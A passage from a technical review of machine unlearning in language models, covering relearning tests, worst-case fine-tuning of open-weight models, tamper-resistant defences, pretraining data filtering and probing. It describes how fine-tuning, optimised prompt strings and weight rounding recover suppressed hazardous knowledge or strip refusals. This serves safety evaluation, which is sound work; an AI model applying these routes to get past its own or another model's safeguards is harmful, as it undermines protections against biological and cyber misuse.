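Many of these tests are arguably too strict for the ordinary uses of unlearning. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for closed models. They suggest that a company could offer the public an unlearned version and give approved users, such as virologists, the original. The company would decide how precisely to store the weights and could test the exact version it runs, so it wouldn't matter much that rounding the weights can restore the knowledge. It would matter more whether users could bring the knowledge back by changing their questions. RMU did well on this in the tests by Jang and colleagues, but ELM failed because of a passage that any user could have pasted in.

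Ren and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, but they think data protection rules may require strong guarantees that personal data has been removed. Suppression might seem enough for privacy too, since someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their address cares mainly about its output, not about what its weights contain. Accepting suppression for harmful knowledge but not for personal data makes sense only while the model stays on its developer's computers.

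Suppression can also leave a privacy problem. Zhang and colleagues measured how easily an outsider could tell which news articles a model had seen in training, on a scale where zero matches a model that never saw them. Gradient ascent with a retain term stopped the model from reproducing the articles word for word, but the model scored 87 on this scale. An outsider could still pick out the articles from the model's unusual behaviour on them.

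## Fine-tuning a model to see what comes back

Rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge by accident. In a relearning test, researchers try to do this deliberately by fine-tuning the treated model briefly and then testing it for the missing knowledge. If a little training restores a lot of knowledge, most of it was probably still in the weights. But models also learn new things through fine-tuning, so a good score afterwards may mean that the knowledge was still there or that the model learned it again during the test.

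Sometimes a model recovers after too little fine-tuning to have plausibly relearned the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model treated with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The treated model scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. After fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set, the material it was allowed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before treatment. Those five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions about the material it was meant to lose.

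A model that shows no knowledge of a forbidden subject after training on five examples might still recover it after five hundred, so a thorough test needs more training. But the more the model is trained on the subject, the more likely it is to learn the material from the test itself rather than recover it.

### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment that allows a lot of retraining without teaching the model the test answers. They start with independent facts, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and apply an unlearning method to both. Then they retrain the model on T and test it on V.

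For example, T might include the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975), and V the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Knowing the first date doesn't help a model work out the second. If training on T brings back the facts in V, the model must have kept them. This can happen when a treatment hides many facts in the same way, because reversing the change for T then also reverses it for V.

The developer's task is to find the unlearning method U that achieves

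min over U of max over A of E[Acc_V(A_T(U(θ)))].

Here θ is the original model's weights, A_T is an attack that can use only the facts in T, Acc_V is accuracy on V, and E is an average over different ways of splitting the facts. A treatment is judged by its result against the best attack. Deeb and Roger mainly tried one attack, retraining on T, so their results give a minimum for how much information the weights still held.

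They used four sets of facts:

- *Years* contains the dates of major events of the twentieth century.
- *MMLU* is the general test, whose subjects they sorted into ten categories with little in common. They used four categories as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* is a reduced version of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They removed questions that tested skills or overlapped with others, which left 785 of about 3,260.
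- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so the researchers had to teach them by fine-tuning first.

The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method to keep the drop in retain-set accuracy to 5% or less. They wrote the facts as plain sentences for unlearning but as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact regardless of how it is presented. Each time, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They tried several training settings and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

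They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining on T)/(accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

Retraining the original model too makes the comparison fairer, because practice with the question format might improve any model's score. For the three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every treatment.

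The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. Suppose the original model gets 68% of four-option questions right and the treated model gets 60%. The recovery rate is 60/68, or 88%. If we first subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, it is 35/43, or 81%. Without the correction, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 25/68, or 37%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge survived.

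Deeb and Roger tested whether stronger unlearning would remove more if it were allowed to damage the rest of the model. They increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates. Retraining often recovered the lost facts even when they dropped the retain term altogether. So the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why these methods fail to remove what they target.

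### Why invented facts looked easier to remove

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. That is close to no recovery, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached an accuracy of at most 31.2% when Deeb and Roger gave it the same retraining.

Fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, in which case further training could easily reverse what it added. The evidence comes from only one data set, but it supports the concern that benchmarks such as TOFU, which also use invented facts, make unlearning look easier than it is for knowledge learned in pretraining.

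The result also depended on whether the data contained duplicate names. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining did bring the birthdays back, but a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared.

A relearning test could also fail by missing knowledge that is still there. To check for this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. Since the layers that had learned the birthdays could no longer change, the information had to still be there.

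They made the hiding as selective as they could by using other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model couldn't succeed just by refusing to discuss birthdays and had to treat some names differently. After the treatment, it got 35% right on the birthdays it was meant to lose and 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining on T quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays in V to 83%.

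The test therefore works on at least one model known to contain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it might still fail if a treatment hid each fact in a different part of the model, because restoring the facts in T would not restore those in V.

### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that many relearning tests can't distinguish old knowledge from new. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model couldn't have known anything about these authors beforehand, but fine-tuning still significantly improved its accuracy on other questions from the same set.

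This probably happens because the questions share patterns unrelated to the facts. For example, if the right answer is often the longest option, a model can learn that from one set of questions and use it on another. A researcher who ran the same test on a model after unlearning could easily mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

This is a serious objection to tests that don't include a model with no knowledge of the subject. Deeb and Roger had such a model for the birthdays but not for the other three sets of facts. The objection seems weakest for *Years*, where every option is a year and its length doesn't hint at the answer. It is stronger for WMDP-Deduped, where some of the apparent recovery could have come from the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in the original biology questions.

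A prompt can also carry information into a model. In the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, an automated search found a string of 100 tokens that raised a treated model's accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%. The model had about 32,000 tokens to choose from, so the string could hold up to

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about

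1,300 × 0.55 × log₂(4) = 1,430 bits.

The string was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain all the answers it produced, but this doesn't show that it contained them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it couldn't have revealed the answers to the other questions.

To see whether a prompt could add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test answers and used it to find a similar string. Placing the string before each question raised the ordinary version's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string added information. But the string may also have helped the model use biology it already knew.

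Another problem is that recovery can depend on how the tester measures it. After fine-tuning, treated models again gave the highest probability to the letter of the right option about as often as before treatment. When Feng and colleagues instead scored the probability of the answer's words, accuracy recovered much less, especially after NPO. With the 100-token string, accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the letters but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

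An attacker needs usable explanations, so a test that only recovers the letters of multiple-choice answers may exaggerate the danger. But if a model reliably picks the right letter and no shortcut or outside information explains it, the weights must contain something about the answer, even if the model can't write it out.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit how much information a test can add, report that limit, and check for recovery in several formats. They also suggest using a measure of memorisation:

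compression ratio = (length of a text)/(length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it).

If a prompt of 10 tokens makes the model reproduce a passage of 40 tokens exactly, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 4, and the prompt is probably too short to have supplied the whole passage. A high ratio is strong evidence that the passage is still in the weights. A low ratio proves little, since a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it.

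Choosing the training data carefully also helps. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests models after relearning on data that gives no direct information about the test questions, which rules out the simplest kind of re-teaching. Shared patterns could still help a model, as they helped Phi-1.5, so comparison with a model that never knew the material is still the best check.

### Undoing refusal training

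Re-teaching is less of a concern with refusal training, because researchers can often undo that training without dangerous material. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a small number of harmful examples could break a model's refusals, and that ordinary, harmless training sets could weaken them by accident. If a model fine-tuned only on harmless examples gives correct answers about dangerous biology, it can't have learned those answers from the fine-tuning.

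Other groups removed the safeguards of various open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, and people have since published "uncensored" versions of many of them. Little had changed by November 2026. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still warn that a few harmful examples can undo safety training and that harmless fine-tuning can erode it. The framework is a joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists reversing safety fine-tuning as one way malicious users can remove a model's safeguards.

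Few people have the skill and computing power to fine-tune the largest open-weight models. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a well-equipped group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. The difficulty of the attack therefore matters less than it might seem, since only one group has to carry it out.

### Developers who attack their own models

Some developers now fine-tune their models to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish the weights. The best-documented case is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, a model the company released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. That rate describes only the model as released, and an attacker can change the model.

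The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with a strong technical team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a similar model from scratch. They first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many jailbreaks, by contrast, make a model's answers worse.

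They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. One biology test required written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

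Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and using the browser. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test questions, fine-tuning made no clear difference. We would expect these results if the training mainly released abilities the model already had.

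The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models of the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well on outside tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

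A study like this doesn't need to distinguish recovered knowledge from new knowledge, since either would help an attacker. It is therefore better for judging whether a release is safe than whether a treatment removed anything. It can also miss the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they say that adding back the hazardous documents filtered out of pretraining might have produced a more dangerous model.

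Thinking Machines, another AI company, ran its own worst-case fine-tuning study before releasing its Inkling model in July 2026. It also tested the model internally and gave four outside organisations early access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download. The comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available. But they warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level of risk, even if each adds only a little and looks acceptable beside the one before it.

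Tse and colleagues say worst-case fine-tuning is necessary before any open-weight release. They say simulated attacks give tighter upper bounds on what a model could do than ordinary tests do. That seems too generous, because an attacker may try something the developer didn't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious and says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

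### Defences that slow fine-tuning down

RepNoise is one attempt to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. It adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful text, so that an attacker's training has less to build on. Deeb and Roger retrained a model supplied by the method's designers, trying an unusually wide range of training settings. The best settings restored accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model.

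Another method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. In tests reported in the paper that introduced it, TAR was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a small set of numbers instead of all the model's weights. Like RepNoise, TAR could be defeated by changing the attack.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still puts the limit of the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods at several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. That figure is hard to judge because a step can involve a few examples or hundreds, and can change the weights a little or a lot. Even a standardised count means little without a comparison model that was never trained on the behaviour.

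Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a simplified account of how a defence can raise the number of steps without removing anything. They divide a model's internal activity into directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along each one. Along direction k, the share of the treatment that an attacker reverses in n training steps is roughly

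recovery = 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × n),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ_k² is 0.03 for one direction and 0.0003 for another. After 100 steps, the attacker has reversed 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. After 10,000 steps, the second has also reached 95%. The change along the second direction looked permanent only because the test was short.

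### A method built to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variance. Many texts share these directions, so training on almost any related text can restore them. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves these directions out of the loss so that unlearning works mainly through the others. They argue that these minor directions are hard to restore even with long training, because they hold details specific to each text, and training on other texts changes them in conflicting ways.

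MCU can be added to existing methods. The best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of certain layers away from its original value, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on V before and after retraining on T. The original Llama 3.1 model scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity. The last row replaces MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older technique that looks for weights where small changes make little difference.

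| Treatment | Biology, before → after | Cybersecurity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.2% → 28.5% |

With MCU, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's score on MMLU barely changed. This is a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger tested. The results also weaken the re-teaching objection to their design, because if training on T taught shortcuts that worked on V, these models should have learned them too.

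Much of the improvement came from CIR, however, and SAM did better than MCU in cybersecurity. V contained only about 29 biology questions and 41 cybersecurity questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues chose how many directions to remove partly by looking at accuracy after the attack, which could make the method look better than it is, although most of the other values they tried gave similar results.

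They also tried an attack aimed at MCU, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the treated one to reproduce the original's internal activity on T. Accuracy on V reached only 28.0% in biology and 28.7% in cybersecurity. When the model had been treated with gradient ascent instead, the same attack brought accuracy back to at least the original level in both subjects. The attack is a useful test because it targets the changes MCU makes, although nobody who already had the original model would need to repair the treated one.

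Xiao and colleagues leave tests of MCU against jailbreaks and rounding of the weights to future work. These tests matter because the two attacks they ran both train on T and look for recovery on V. Deeb and Roger had warned that such a test could miss facts that a treatment had hidden separately, and MCU deliberately works through details that differ from text to text. MCU may have removed the knowledge, or hidden each fact so that training on the others doesn't help to recover it. Rounding the weights could help to distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't depend on any connection between T and V.

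## Comparing treated models with models that never learned the material

The low scores of the models treated with MCU are hard to interpret without knowing what a model that never had the knowledge would score after the same retraining. Medical laboratories deal with a similar problem by testing a sample known to be free of the disease alongside the patients' samples, because a positive result on that sample means something is wrong with the test.

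Suppose a developer retrains three models on some facts and tests them on others. The original model scores 70%, the treated model 62%, and a model that never saw any of the facts 33%. The never-trained model beats the 25% expected from guessing because the retraining taught it something, perhaps the question format or the fact that the longest option is often right. The treated model probably learned the same things, so only the points above 33 are evidence of old knowledge. The share that survived the treatment, or excess recovery, is

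(treated − never trained)/(original − never trained) = (62 − 33)/(70 − 33) ≈ 78%.

Dividing 62 by 70, as Deeb and Roger did, would give 89%. This figure and the excess recovery can differ much more than they do here. If the never-trained model had reached 58%, with the other two scores unchanged, the excess recovery would be 4/12, or 33%. On a test of 157 questions, the number Deeb and Roger used, chance typically moves each score by about four points, so nobody could confidently distinguish that result from zero.

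The calculation assumes that the model that never learned the material matches the others in every other way. A smaller or less well-trained model would learn less from the retraining, and its low score would make the treated model seem to have kept more than it did. A good match is easy to make when the material consists of invented facts. For knowledge learned in pretraining, the developer has to repeat the pretraining without the forbidden material, which few can afford.

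### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they replaced text related to biological threats with other text, so that every model trained for equally long.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 papers on the forbidden topics. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, that keeps ordinary text and removes hazardous biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

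The strongest version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word list catches. A weaker version uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removes about 5% of documents instead of 9%. Both versions are crude, since a harmless article about vaccines could easily contain two of the listed terms. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology.

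The study compared the filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU. On tests that used only prompts, the two methods did about equally well, with each slightly ahead on one of the two question formats. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 worked examples, while filtering held up better on average against an automated search for prompts that would bring out the answers.

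O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forbidden papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats.

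The Wikipedia result shows why it is useful to test models known never to have learned the material. If the articles had taught the answers, or had given the models practice that helped on the test, the filtered models should have improved too. They didn't, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the weights.

These results also show that the prompt tests clearly fail as a surrogate endpoint. A model's scores on those tests were not enough to predict whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, but knowing how the developer had treated the model as well would have been. Prentice's main criterion rules out this pattern in a valid surrogate. The multiple-choice scores were even slightly misleading, because they favoured circuit breaking.

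### What filtering doesn't prevent

To measure how well the filtered models could use dangerous text in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and posed each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the filtered models from using the abstract, until the researchers also fine-tuned them.

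O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the right document for the model could also read it themselves, though not everyone would understand it.

Filtering may also be a poor way to change a model's dispositions, even if it can remove capabilities that depend on specific knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't reproduce them without having seen those documents. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no rare information.

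Running 10,000 steps is not a high barrier either. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect assembling the training material to be harder, and think it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, but in some fields the material is free.

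### Biology models that relearned quickly

Evo 2 is a model of DNA rather than language. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data so that it would be of little use for designing dangerous viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined whether fine-tuning could undo the effect of this exclusion. They fine-tuned the version with seven billion weights on some viruses and tested it on others.

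When the test species was closely related to those in the fine-tuning data, Evo 2 needed only 50 steps, less than an hour on one processor, to predict that species' DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA. It improved much more slowly when the test viruses were more distant relatives. In one family, its uncertainty about the next letter of DNA fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps, and in another it hardly fell after 2,000.

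This looks more like new learning than the return of hidden knowledge. Closely related viruses have similar genomes, so training a model on one teaches it a good deal about the others. Deeb and Roger, by contrast, used facts that are independent of one another.

Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 could rank mutations in human viruses by their effects. The correlation between its ranking and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Both correlations are low, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are still too limited to exploit easily. But they reached 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity. The model had apparently learned something relevant to viruses from the DNA that the filter allowed. A model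 that never saw the excluded data may therefore still have part of the ability that the filter was meant to prevent.

In a second study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its abilities. Neither team could measure how much of the loss the fine-tuning had reversed, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues make this point about Black and colleagues' work. Calculating excess recovery requires both a model that learned the material and one that never did. Researchers studying unlearning usually have the first but lack the second, whereas here the model that had learned the material was missing.

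Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap in October 2026 by training matched pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins then almost eliminated the difference. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The cost rose steeply with size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't look for cheaper attacks. Collecting the data would add little to the cost, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

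These models had never seen the viral proteins, so their quick recovery can't mean that the filter had only hidden what they knew. If someone had treated an unfiltered protein model with an unlearning method and then restored its abilities for $80, the low price would not have proved that the method only suppressed them, because teaching a never-trained model costs about the same.

Another experiment by Maiwald and colleagues shows why the original model needs the same retraining as the others. They fine-tuned their largest models on laboratory data about non-viral proteins. The filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the unfiltered model also improved and finished 0.091 ahead. The gap between them had started at about 0.116, so it narrowed by only about a fifth.

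### How clean the reference model is

A model meant never to learn the material can still learn whatever the data filter misses. Dangerous or specialised information often appears as a sentence or two in a document about something else, so a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that information or discard the rest of the document with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. As a harmless test case, they tried to prevent their models from learning medicine while still letting them learn the rest of biology.

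After token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model with medical tokens filtered from its training data needed 13 times as much as the model treated with RMU, but the model with medical documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as much. Compared only with the document-filtered model, RMU would have seemed to come close to real removal.

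This is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the subject probably matters. Medicine appears in all kinds of writing, so many medical sentences would get past a document filter, while the biology of dangerous pathogens is mostly confined to specialist papers. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to err on the side of discarding too much.

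Rathi and Radford tested the concern that a model trained without material on a subject might not recognise when to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

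### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests training a blank model on a teacher model's outputs instead, since the copy that started blank was slow to learn Korean. They then replaced its English-only teacher with an ordinary unlearned model, which any developer could make. The new teacher still had Korean hidden in its weights, but little of it showed in the outputs the blank model learned from.

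The copies relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and its copy relearned faster than the copies of better teachers. A low score on the forget set is therefore more meaningful for a teacher than for a model that a developer plans to release, because the copy learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

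Training a blank model costs nearly as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 nothing of the old model remains. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. More damage makes the result harder to reverse but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues place each result on a scale much like excess recovery:

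robustness = (UNDO − unlearned only)/(filtered − unlearned only),

where each term is a model's performance on the forbidden task after relearning. For example, if relearning brings the unlearned model to 60%, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 28%, the robustness is (28 − 60)/(20 − 60), or 80%.

On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched filtering with 60–80% of the computation and required labelling only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO was less successful on a real model, a version of Gemma 2 with two billion weights. It slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but MMLU scores fell by about 5% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues think that they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of what its developer had used for pretraining. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer training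 run.

### Keeping the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

A different approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls where in the weights it goes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. During pretraining, text on the forbidden subject adjusts only a small reserved part of the model, which the developer later sets to zero.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They tested it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. They then deleted the reserved weights and counted the fine-tuning steps the model needed to catch up with an ordinary one.

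| Treatment | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 |

Comparison with the filtered models shows that the model that underwent deletion relearned biology about as slowly as models that had seen little of it. A comparison with RMU alone would have shown only that deletion lasted seven times as long. The model with deletion was slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its learning, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general level. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the model with deletion learned at the same pace as the one trained without biology articles, so the result shows that deletion can match filtering, but not that it is better.

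The method's main advantage is that it tolerates mistakes in labelling. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

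Filtering has another drawback for companies that want to offer dangerous knowledge to vetted customers. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because each set of abilities requires a separately trained model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing different combinations of modules gave results close to those of separately filtered models, with about a fifth of the training compute in the main comparison. The results stayed close for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on the missing subjects. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of a conventional unlearning method.

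Their fine-tuning test was weak, though. It used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker could partly restore the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions, and didn't test whether later training, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation between modules. The protection applies only to copies without the modules, so anyone who stole the complete model would also get the knowledge in them.

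If the approach works at full scale, it could also make relearning tests much easier to run. A developer could remove the model's virology module and use the result as a rough stand-in for a model that never learned virology when testing other treatments, without a second pretraining run. Someone would first have to check this stand-in against a model trained on filtered data, as Roland and colleagues did at smaller sizes.

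In October 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applied a similar idea to models that had already learned the dangerous material. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, or "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. Further training on hazardous text changes only a set of removable experts and the routers that choose between experts. Meanwhile, the original experts train on ordinary text with the removable ones switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge they already hold "loses its support and decays".

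A model whose knowledge has decayed is not equivalent to one that never learned it, because harmless training can shrink the trace of a lesson without erasing it, as Rosati and colleagues' one-weight example showed. The method also freezes the parts of the model that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge stored there remains after the developer deletes the removable experts.

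## Measurements inside the model

Hazardous knowledge left in a model's frozen, shared weights may never show in its answers. Relearning tests can bring it out, but they change the model and may teach it something new. Researchers therefore also look for hidden knowledge directly, without altering the weights. These methods can miss knowledge that the model still has (a false negative) or indicate knowledge that it lacks (a false positive), sometimes because the measuring tool supplied it.

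Most of these methods read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The weights don't change with the text, so a fact can be stored in them without appearing in the activations if nothing in the text leads the model to compute it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each question, the researchers prepare one right answer and one wrong one, taking the wrong one from the model's own mistakes where possible. They run the question through the model with each answer and record the activations h at the last token. For every layer they then fit

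p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and training adjusts only w and b. They pick the layer whose probe best separates right answers from wrong ones, and report its average p for the right answers to new questions.

A high average probe score for right answers suggests that the model represents which answers are right, even if it never gives them. But a probe that classified every answer as right would also produce a high average, so the score means little without the average for wrong answers.

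The probe may also learn the task itself. Researchers keep probes linear because, as *More Room for Language* (2024) explains, they want to measure what the model has stored, not what a complex probe could work out. But if a layer has 4,000 numbers and the researchers train on 600 examples, even a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Testing on new questions exposes this memorisation, but not shortcuts such as the right answer usually being the longest.

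It also helps to run the same probes on a control model. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) repeated its probes of grammatical features on a model with random, untrained weights, where the probes were considerably less accurate. For unlearning, a model trained without the forget set is a better control, because an untrained model lacks all other knowledge too.

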